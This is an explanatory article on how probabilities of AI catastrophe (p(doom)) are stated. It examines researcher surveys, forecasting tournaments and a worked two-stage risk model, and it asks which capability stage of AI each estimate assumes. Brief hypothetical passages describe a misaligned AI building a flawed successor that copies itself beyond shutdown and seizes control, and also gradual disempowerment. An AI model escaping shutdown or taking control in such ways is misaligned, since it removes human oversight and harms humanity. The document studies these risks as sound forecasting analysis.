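# The capability stage assumed by published probabilities of AI catastrophe

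## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe leaves open

A probability of AI catastrophe is an estimate, usually a single percentage, of the chance that AI will kill all humans or permanently take control of the future from them. Researchers and journalists often call it p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as a subjective probability and notes that there is no standard way to calculate one. The estimates come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, arguments that multiply the probabilities of a chain of premises, and individuals' statements in interviews, posts and books. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists one estimate below 0.01%, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports one of 99.99%.

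Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but some of it arises because people are answering different questions under the same name. They often don't say how capable the AI is when things go irreversibly wrong. According to Axios's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, so the estimates are mostly about systems that nobody had yet built. Those could be the first systems able to transform the economy or much stronger successors. Someone who fears the early systems may well give the same percentage as someone who fears only their successors.

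### Five things behind "10%"

The figure of 10% was in the headlines in September 2026 after Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%, without saying how much more. Such a figure has a definite meaning only if its author specifies the event, the cause, the deadline, the condition and the stage of failure.

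Hubinger's estimate is for an event in which everybody dies, but other people use "doom" more loosely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from two outcomes that leave people alive. One is a collapse from which civilisation can never recover. The other is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation, possibly while living in comfort. The usual umbrella term is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Philosophers haven't settled on a definition of that term either. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves) surveys four broad approaches, only one of which is based on extinction. AI takeover is a different event, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, whether or not anyone dies.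 A disaster could also kill billions of people without being any of these, if the survivors rebuilt. In *quick polls on agi doom*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom, so even this tiny, self-selected sample disagreed about what the word covers.

The cause matters because AI could contribute to the same event in several ways. It might be misaligned, pursuing goals its developers never intended, or it might do exactly what a malicious user wants. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that some people's p(doom) covers only misalignment, while other people's also covers misuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats AI takeover as one "grand challenge" among several. The choice of cause also affects the capability level an estimate assumes. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people can do severe harm by misusing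 systems with little autonomy, so a forecaster who adds misuse to an estimate is probably adding risk from weaker systems.

Deadlines tend to get lost when an estimate is repeated. Hubinger's ten-year estimate runs to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade" instead, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but then restates the claim as "by 2030", which shortens the period to about four years. Other people set no deadline. The length of the period can change the probability greatly. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 9.6% over ten years and about 52% between 2026 and 2100. Without further assumptions, a probability for a shorter period gives only a minimum for a longer one. As AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers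 explains, a 5% chance within 100 years means a chance of at least 5% over all time.

A stated probability may also leave unclear whether it is conditional. A conditional estimate gives the chance of catastrophe if something else happens, such as the arrival by 2070 of AI that can replace human labour in general. An unconditional estimate also accounts for the chance that nobody builds the dangerous system, or that it arrives after the period the estimate covers. If such AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and weaker AI cannot cause the catastrophe, then a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives is a 5% chance overall.

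A stated probability of catastrophe also depends on how much effort it assumes people will make to prevent it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for this century already allows for a serious effort to reduce the risk, and that the figure without such an effort would probably be far higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, against 5% among AI researchers. The audience's question was adapted from a survey of those researchers, with a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development added. The added word may have contributed to the difference, but so may the kind of person who goes to an event on AI risk, and these data can't separate the two effects.

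That leaves the stage of failure, which is the capability level of the system whose behaviour makes the catastrophe irreversible. Hubinger doesn't specify this stage. In the fuller version of his statement in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he adds that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that he means a superintelligence would do the killing. The researchers' survey doesn't specify the stage either. The question behind the 5% was about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which could include a system at any capability level. Readers therefore supply a level themselves. The Washington Examiner did so in the headline of *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), which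 applied the survey's figure to a level not mentioned in the quoted wording.

More formal estimates can have the same problem. The forum post *are we locked into p doom* tries to map the standard argument as a probability tree, but the root of the tree is "dangerous AI occurs", and there is no agreement on which capabilities make a system dangerous. Such a tree can have carefully estimated branches without specifying the capability stage they assume.

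### The capability levels

Forecasters have names for levels of capability. The table lists them roughly from weaker to stronger, except for transformative AI, which comes last because it has no fixed place in the order.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| APS system | An AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI roughly able to replace human labour in general; each source defines it differently |
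| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | In the AI Impacts surveys, unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Superintelligence | AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work |
| Transformative AI (TAI) | AI that changes the economy on a very large scale |

The term "APS" comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). "Advanced capability" means beating the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. The system must also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. It need not be good at everything, so it can be less capable than AGI. A superintelligence that meets these conditions is also an APS system, since the term sets no upper limit on capability.

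Whether AGI comes before HLMI depends on how each is defined, and surveys use HLMI for different levels of capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also quotes an older survey's definition of HLMI as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is about the same level as AGI. The AI Impacts definition requires machines to be better and cheaper at every task, so HLMI in that sense is a good deal further off.

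Transformative AI is harder to place at a capability stage, because it is defined by its effects. One forecasting tournament set the threshold at a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. A system's abilities don't determine when that happens. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from when it is deployed and when society later measurably changes. When American factories electrified, productivity across the sector lagged adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, and capable AI might speed up its own deployment, so the gap could be much shorter for AI, but nobody knows how short.

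TAI arguably comes before AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls AGI a vague goalpost because AI abilities are so uneven that AI might automate large parts of the economy before it can fold clothes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* places TAI after AGI, with TAI and superintelligence in one column and HLMI and AGI in another. A forecast of "catastrophe from transformative AI" could therefore mean catastrophe from an uneven system that is good at office work, or from one that no human can match at anything.

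None of this settles where on the capability scale the danger starts. Sarma and colleagues think dangerous capabilities, for example in cyberattack or biology, may come before AGI on any definition of it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) replaces the scale with the concept of "prepotent AI", which is transformative AI that humanity cannot stop once someone has deployed it. It argues that superintelligence is plausibly sufficient for an existential threat, but that a system could pose one without all of a superintelligence's skills. High replication speed or social skill might be enough. If that's right, a forecaster who considers only superintelligence leaves out part of the risk.

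### Condition, minimum or culprit

An estimate may specify a capability level without specifying the stage at which failure would occur. For example, "there is a 10% chance of catastrophe from AGI" has at least three readings.

A stated probability may be conditional on AGI. A 10% estimate then means that if AGI exists, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe by the deadline, and the system that causes it could be a superintelligence built years after AGI. Axios writes that many AI leaders and researchers think p(doom) becomes more likely with the arrival of AGI. This could be true even if every AGI-level system were harmless, because the danger could come from later systems.

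AGI may instead be a minimum, so that the 10% counts failures by AGI and by anything stronger. Carlsmith's estimate works this way, with APS systems as the minimum. He deliberately includes systems weaker than AGI, and a superintelligence that meets the three criteria also counts. His total therefore doesn't show how much of the risk comes from systems that barely meet the criteria.

Finally, the AGI-level system may itself be the one that fails. The sentence gives the capability stage of the failing system only on this reading. Readers can easily mistake a condition of the estimate for the cause of the catastrophe, particularly since "AGI risk" is common shorthand for all three readings.

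### Two forecasters who both say 10%

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes event tree analysis, a method from reliability engineering. The analyst starts from an initiating event, follows the branches along which safety systems hold or fail, and puts a probability on each branch point. A tree for AI catastrophe with only two stages can show how much the assumed stage matters. Here, the early stage is the first systems able to transform the economy, and the later stage is their much stronger successors.

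Write *r*₁ for the chance that early-stage systems arrive by the deadline, and *f*₁ for the chance that one of them then causes the catastrophe. With probability 1 − *f*₁ humanity gets through. In that case *r*₂ is the chance that later-stage systems also arrive in time, and *f*₂ the chance that one of those causes the catastrophe by the deadline. Adding the two ways of failing gives

*P* = *r*₁ × [*f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁) × *r*₂ × *f*₂].

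The formula leaves out catastrophes caused by AI systems weaker than those in the early stage, and it treats a continuous increase in capability as two steps. In the example below, two invented forecasters use the formula.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| *r*₁, early stage arrives | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *f*₁, failure at the early stage | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| *r*₂, later stage then arrives in time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
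| *f*₂, failure at the later stage | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Risk from the early stage | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Risk from the later stage | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Total, *P* | 9.8% | 9.9% |

A and B would both tell a journalist "10%", but they agree on when AI will arrive and on little else. A places about four fifths of the risk at the early stage, while B places less than a tenth there. Averaging their estimates also gives 10%, which hides the disagreement.

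A's and B's forecasts differ noticeably only when the question is which system fails, or when the later stage is the condition or the minimum. Given that early-stage systems arrive, their probabilities of catastrophe are nearly the same, at 12.3% for A and 12.4% for B. Making the early stage a minimum leaves their totals unchanged, because both stages meet it.

Suppose the early systems arrive and humanity gets through that stage without a catastrophe. A's remaining risk is then *r*₂ × *f*₂, or 2.5%, much lower than before. B's is 11.5%, higher than before, because the stage B considers more dangerous is still to come and is now more likely to arrive. A longer deadline that raises *r*₂ from 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else would also separate them, increasing A's total to 11.2% and B's to 17.2%.

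The best reason to disregard the assumed capability stage is the possibility of a fast takeoff, meaning a very short time between human-level AI and vastly superhuman AI. A commenter on *stop talking about p doom*, Isaac King's post about the ambiguities of the term, notes that in some classic fast-takeoff scenarios the risk in the first few years after AGI is close to the whole risk, so such distinctions matter little. That seems right for those scenarios, because nobody would have time to act differently between two stages that are three weeks apart. But the commenter adds that people now worry about a much wider range of threats, many of which take longer to play out.

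If years separate the two stages, the later numbers depend on what happens in the earlier one. A commenter on *the problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if AIs about as good as humans exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, the superhuman ones will arrive in a crucially different world. The human-level systems could help people check their successors, which would lower *f*₂. But people might also have handed so much over to AI by then that *f*₂ is higher. A forecaster therefore can't sensibly choose *f*₂ by imagining a superintelligence in today's world.

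Forecasters rarely publish components like these. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the total differently, into four probabilities, and reports that, as far as its authors knew in 2025, nobody had elicited expert estimates of any of them. Shendruk makes a more basic objection to all such figures, which is that they are hunches with a percent sign and that more elaborate methods can't help when there are no data to put into them. She is right that splitting a hunch in two doesn't make it evidence. But it does let other people see what the hunch is about, and a forecaster who has no view on *f*₁ and *f*₂ has a reason to trust the original 10% less.

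### When several systems share the blame

A forecaster who is willing to name the failing system may still find it hard to do so, because different systems can be responsible for different steps in a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish four steps, each of which needs its own explanation: the initiating failure, its spread, the failure of a protective barrier, and the loss of any realistic chance of recovery.

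Suppose a company trains an early-stage system with a flaw in its goals that nobody notices. The system does most of the work of building its successor, which inherits the flaw. The successor copies itself to places where no one can shut it down, and some years later it uses its position to take control away from people. On the definition above this is a later-stage failure, because the successor's escape made the outcome irreversible, even though the flaw began at the early stage and any deaths come long after the escape. But a forecaster could reasonably blame the early system, and might well report this as an early-stage failure.

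Gradual disempowerment is even harder to tie to a single capability level. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path with no decisive incident, on which people delegate more and more decisions until they cannot realistically take them back. Companies might replace the underlying models many times along the way, and perhaps no single model would make the loss permanent. In that case, a forecaster could justify at most a range of capability levels.

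The choice of rule can change the numbers a great deal. Suppose B thinks that half of the later-stage catastrophes would trace back to a flaw in an early system. With B's beliefs about what will happen unchanged, the early stage accounts for 8% of B's risk if catastrophes are classified by the system that makes the outcome irreversible, and 54% if they are classified by where the flaw began.

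## Surveys of AI researchers

Like the fictional Forecasters A and B, thousands of AI researchers have given single probabilities of catastrophe with no breakdown by stage. Most of them did so in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which has been run four times by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Journalists who write that AI researchers see a 5% or 10% chance of extinction are usually quoting one of these surveys. The respondents answered several differently worded questions, none of which identifies the system that causes the catastrophe.

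### The four AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts sends the survey to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. It used two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and has used six venues since 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of that year's questions matched those in the two earlier rounds.

The table's last two columns give the years by which the respondents' combined forecasts reach a 50% chance of HLMI and of "full automation of labor". AI Impacts defines full automation of labor as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

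| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the results of the last round only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although 2,778 people had answered the year before. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

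Response rates this low would matter a great deal if people who worry about AI were more likely to reply. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues kept the invitation vague about the subject and offered $50 for taking part. They looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to change the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, which is evidence against the sample being full of activists. But many of the others, not having thought extensively about the subject, probably had no particular system in mind when they gave a probability.

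Other biases are harder to rule out. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers at the leading AI companies know the most about the strongest systems, but Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself thinks the 2024 sample probably has too few of them, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws names.

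### An assumed HLMI and an undefined "advanced AI"

Nearly every respondent in 2023 was asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "will at some point exist". They then divided 100% probability among five kinds of impact on humanity "in the long run", from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues also asked respondents one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

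| What respondents gave a probability for | Capability level | Deadline | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI | HLMI, as a condition | None | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | None | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | "Advanced", undefined | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
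| "Future AI advances" causing it within 100 years | None | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The first of these questions is conditional on HLMI being built but is not limited to catastrophes that HLMI causes, so the answers also cover those caused by far stronger successors. The condition does exclude human extinction caused by a weaker system before HLMI, because nobody would be left to build HLMI.

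The extinction questions are even less restrictive, since "future AI advances" could involve AI at any capability level. The question about control uses the word "advanced", but AI Impacts sets no threshold for it, so a researcher could reasonably apply it to the best chatbot of the day.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. A separate 2023 question about "future AI advances" also had a median of 5%. Only the first three figures are conditional estimates, so comparing the 2016 figure with the one for "future AI advances" doesn't show that opinion has held steady.

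Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey, partly because it assumed HLMI would be built. He objected that not every AI researcher assumes this, and that almost any answer to a question that does could support an alarming conclusion. He is right about the long-run question, which asks for an estimate conditional on HLMI existing, so someone who thinks it probably never will could still answer 5%.

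The objection doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, because respondents could allow for HLMI never arriving. Grace and colleagues included these questions partly to find out what people meant by "extremely bad". The medians were at least as high as the median for the long-run question, so the 5% doesn't seem to result from the assumption of HLMI.

### What the four answers imply together

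AI Impacts didn't ask respondents which system they were imagining, but comparing their answers shows that some are inconsistent with each other.

The median probability respondents gave to extinction from losing control of AI was 10%, while the median for extinction from AI advances in general was 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more probable of the two. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each person got only one of the questions. But AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs.

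The gap is smaller than it looks from the medians. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them answer 10% or higher. That share was 47% for the broad question and 51% for the narrow one. In groups of this size, a four-point difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could well be chance. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) found the same medians, 5% and 10%, but its groups had only 149 and 162 people, so it adds little evidence.

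If the effect is real, one possible reason is that losing control of a machine is a specific scenario, and people tend to judge a specific scenario more likely than a vague category that includes it. Another is that the word "advanced" in "future advanced AI systems" made respondents think of more capable AI than "future AI advances" did, which changed their answers. The surveys can't distinguish these explanations because the two questions differ in both respects.

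The long-run question and the broad extinction question also allow a rough calculation of how much risk respondents see in systems weaker than HLMI. For any one respondent, write *h* for the chance that HLMI ever exists, *c* for the chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, and *w* for the chance that weaker AI causes the catastrophe. If "extremely bad" and "extinction or disempowerment" mean about the same thing, the total risk is

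*T* = *h* × *c* + *w*.

Since *h* can't be more than 1, *w* must be at least *T* − *c*. The mean answer to the long-run question (*c*) was 9%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 16.2% for the broad extinction question (*T*). That makes *w* at least 7.2 percentage points on average. Taken at face value, these answers imply that AI researchers attribute at least 44% of the risk to AI that never reaches HLMI.

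That result probably isn't true, because the difference in question formats could produce the gap on its own. A respondent with no idea might type 50% into an empty box, but put 20% on each outcome when asked to divide 100% among five. If a quarter of the sample did this and everyone else gave the same answer to both questions, the means would differ by 7.5 points. The mean for the long-run question is also unstable. It was 14% in 2022, with the same wording. The medians of the two questions are equal, so they show no sign of extra risk from weaker systems.

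### When HLMI arrives and what comes after it

The question with a 100-year limit rules out systems that arrive after 2123. How much this narrows down the stage of failure depends on when a respondent expects the strong systems to arrive, and the 2023 answers on timing are badly inconsistent. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but of full automation of labour only by 2116. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably also do every job, or nearly every job, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are so far apart.

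The paper mentions some possible causes of the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and for full automation. Only respondents who got the HLMI question had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the full automation question, respondents gave dates for four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of such a job, they may well have given a later date for all occupations. The form of the timing question also affected the HLMI forecasts. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years when respondents named the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and within 34 years when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

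If HLMI arrives in 2047, the 100-year question covers 76 years of HLMI and whatever follows it. If it arrives in 2116, the question covers only seven, and nearly all the AI of the next century would be weaker than HLMI. The same people might give either date, depending on which question they got, so the deadline is weak evidence of which systems they were worried about. Adding the deadline also changed the answers only slightly, lowering the share who gave a probability of at least 10% from 47% to 41%, which suggests that most respondents who see a substantial risk expect it within the century.

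Respondents also answered questions about what would follow HLMI. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance that they would be within thirty. In 2016 the thirty-year figure was 50%. Their median view of the argument that AI doing its own research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold was "even chance". (That kind of feedback is also the subject of the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).)

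The typical respondent therefore expects the gap between HLMI and superintelligence to probably last more than two years but more likely than not to end within thirty. Anyone who answers a question about the long-run impact of HLMI with that expectation is mostly thinking about a world that also contains superintelligence, but their answer doesn't show how much of the risk they attribute to each. Suppose the median answer of 5% covers only catastrophes from HLMI itself or from a superintelligence that arrives within thirty years. A respondent could give that answer if they thought that HLMI was certain to be harmless and that superintelligence had a 60% chance of arriving in that period and an 8.3% chance of ending in catastrophe if it did, since 0.6 × 8.3% is about 5%. A respondent who attributed the entire 5% to HLMI and thought humanity would be safe after that stage would give the same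 answer.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objects that the 10% for two years makes no sense. By definition HLMI already does everything better and more cheaply than people, and he thinks a machine designed so differently from people would be vastly better from the first day. The definition doesn't quite imply that, because a machine slightly better than every worker would satisfy it. But respondents do seem, as his objection suggests, to treat HLMI as a machine roughly level with humans that then needs years to pull ahead. If so, they answered the long-run question with a weaker machine in mind than the survey defines, one closer to what other forecasters call AGI.

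In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked around 650 people which of eleven traits at least some of the best AI systems would have in 2043, four years before the combined forecast reaches even odds of HLMI. The median respondent thought only one trait, taking actions to attain power, was less likely than not. A takeover by systems at or slightly below the HLMI level would seem to require that trait, so many respondents who gave 5% or 10% may have been thinking of later systems. They may instead have been thinking of an early catastrophe in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm.

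The second possibility has some support. In 2023, 73% of respondents felt substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, in the next thirty years. In the 2024 results reported by Portfolio, the share was again about 70%, while fewer than half felt that much concern about powerful AI with badly set goals. Designing a virus requires much less capable AI than a takeover does. But these figures measure concern rather than probability. People may be concerned about something because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and Grace and colleagues point out that their data can't separate these reasons. Respondents who worry about engineered viruses also may not be worried about extinction.

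### The doubled median of December 2024

In the December 2024 survey, the median answer to the broad extinction question was 10%, up from 5%, and the mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2%. Portfolio also reports a mean of 18.2% across all three extinction questions, which together drew 1,489 answers. About half of respondents (51%) put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

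The Czech Smartmania report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* attributes the 10% median to the 1,489 combined answers, while Portfolio attributes it to the broad question alone. Both can be right, since the combined median is at least 10% if 51% of the combined group answered 10% or higher.

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online guide to AI scenarios, highlights that the median researcher's figure doubled in a year. This is the same jump between round numbers as before. When the three extinction questions are combined in the same way, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 46.5% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Provided AI Impacts used the three wordings in similar proportions both times, fewer than one respondent in twenty had to move from below 10% to 10% or more for the median to double. The samples are large enough that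 the rise is probably not due to chance, but it is a small shift in opinion, better described by the mean, which rose about two percentage points.

Even a large shift would be hard to interpret. Between the two surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved five years closer. Researchers could have raised their estimates only because they expected strong systems sooner, particularly on the 100-year question, or because they had become more afraid of the systems already on the market. A single total can't show which happened. Globaia also notes that the researchers' 10% has no date, so nobody can convert it into a yearly risk.

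### Smaller surveys and the systems they name

Some other surveys have been more specific about the system, though usually with fewer or less representative respondents. The clearest example, and one of the oldest, is from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, where Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants for the chance that various causes would wipe out humanity before 2100. The median answer for superintelligent AI was 5%. Because the question specified superintelligence, a participant who expected a much weaker system to destroy humanity would have had to leave that risk out or put it under one of the other causes.

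In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups of AI researchers about the long-run impact of HLMI, in the older, weaker sense that is close to AGI. The mean probability of an extremely bad impact (existential catastrophe) was 18%. Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in a 2019 survey of 524 researchers. Their definition was also weaker than the one AI Impacts uses, and required machines to beat the median paid worker at almost all economically relevant tasks. According to Grace and colleagues, the median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%.

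These two surveys come close to testing whether people see less danger when the assumed system is weaker, but their results conflict. Zhang and colleagues' 2% is below the 5% median AI Impacts got for its more capable HLMI, while Müller and Bostrom's 18% is above AI Impacts' means of 14% and 9%. The choice of respondents probably matters more here than the definition. Müller and Bostrom drew part of their sample from conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI, whose participants have a particular interest in the subject, whereas Zhang and colleagues contacted NeurIPS and ICML authors. All of these surveys also used HLMI only as a condition for a question about the long run, so a weaker definition changes the starting point but not necessarily the system that causes a catastrophe.

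Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, published as *existential risk from ai survey results*, had 44 respondents, all working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 30% when the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and 20% when it was too little technical safety research. Neither question included a capability level or a deadline, and a future can lose most of its value without anyone dying. A commenter on the post was puzzled that the answers were so much higher than in three earlier anonymous surveys, including the Oxford survey and AI Impacts' first. The sample explains some of the difference, since people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of preventing the danger, and the broader outcome he asked about must explain some of it too.

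The gap between specialists and other researchers has lasted. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, so their risk estimates cover 67 years after AGI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction before 2100.

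A shorter deadline narrows the range of systems that an estimate can cover. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts for the probability that "advanced AI" would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave between 60% and 80%, while others considered the risk low or refused to guess. Neither this survey nor the AI Impacts survey defines "advanced". But if HLMI arrives around 2042, as the December 2024 respondents expected, only eight years remain before the deadline. Someone who gives 70% must think that early systems are dangerous, that much stronger ones will follow quickly, or that the AI Impacts date is too late.

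Other surveys have asked about AI catastrophe without asking for a probability, and their results are even harder to assign to a capability stage. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues of people who publish at computational linguistics conferences. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI or machine-learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Machine-learning systems would include a simple program that mistakes a flock of birds for incoming missiles, so a respondent could agree without expecting AI to become much more capable than it was in 2022.

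In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. One question was more specific about capability, asking about self-improving AI, which can help create a better version of itself that can then continue the process with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that such a system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. These percentages can't be compared with the others because the question was about a major risk rather than a catastrophe.

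The question at least names the system responsible, but respondents disagreed about how far away that system was. Of those surveyed, 26.2% thought that AI could already improve itself in this way, while 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. For the first group, the dangerous system may be one that people were already using in 2026, while for the second it had not yet been built.

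## Forecasting tournaments and forecaster groups

Participants in forecasting tournaments spend weeks or months on a set of questions, argue about them in teams and write down their reasons, whereas survey respondents can give a percentage in seconds without having to explain it. A tournament can therefore provide evidence about the capability stage at which forecasters think a catastrophe would occur, even when its questions don't mention a stage.

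### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest tournament on the subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions, and 89 were experts, some of them on AI. Participants worked in teams over four stages to refine their own forecasts, and each team summarised its arguments in writing. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that good written arguments could win prizes.

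*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion didn't materially change either group's views.

Tournaments normally reward people whose predictions come true, which is hard to do when the predictions are about existential catastrophes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback among the reasons ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores.

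No one knows whether high scorers are also right about 2100. The top fifth of scorers gave lower estimates of the danger than their colleagues. Their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, though only five experts were in that group. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

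The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. These were the median probabilities for AI as the cause:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
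| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Neither definition covers an outcome in which AI systems take permanent control and leave most people alive. A forecaster who thought this was the most likely bad outcome could, without contradiction, give both events a very low probability.

The definitions specify how many people must die but not what kind of AI must cause the deaths. The extinction question was whether "artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each date, and any AI system would count. The dates are only a weak clue to the capability level forecasters assumed, because interpreting them requires knowing how fast each forecaster expected AI to improve. The superforecasters gave a one-in-a-million chance for 2030, so they saw almost no extinction risk in the AI they expected by then. About nine tenths of the extinction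 risk they estimated through 2100 falls after 2050, compared with a little under two thirds for the AI experts.

The teams' written arguments are more informative, and they show that the medians combine forecasts from participants who were picturing quite different systems. One team argued that the probability of extinction was low because only AGI could cause a disaster of that size, and AGI might need another scientific breakthrough. Another team described AI of roughly human intelligence that redesigns itself until it is superintelligent and only then finds ways to exterminate people. On the catastrophe question, a third team listed risks from people using narrow AI, or systems built for particular tasks, in war, in work with pathogens, or to run energy and food supplies.

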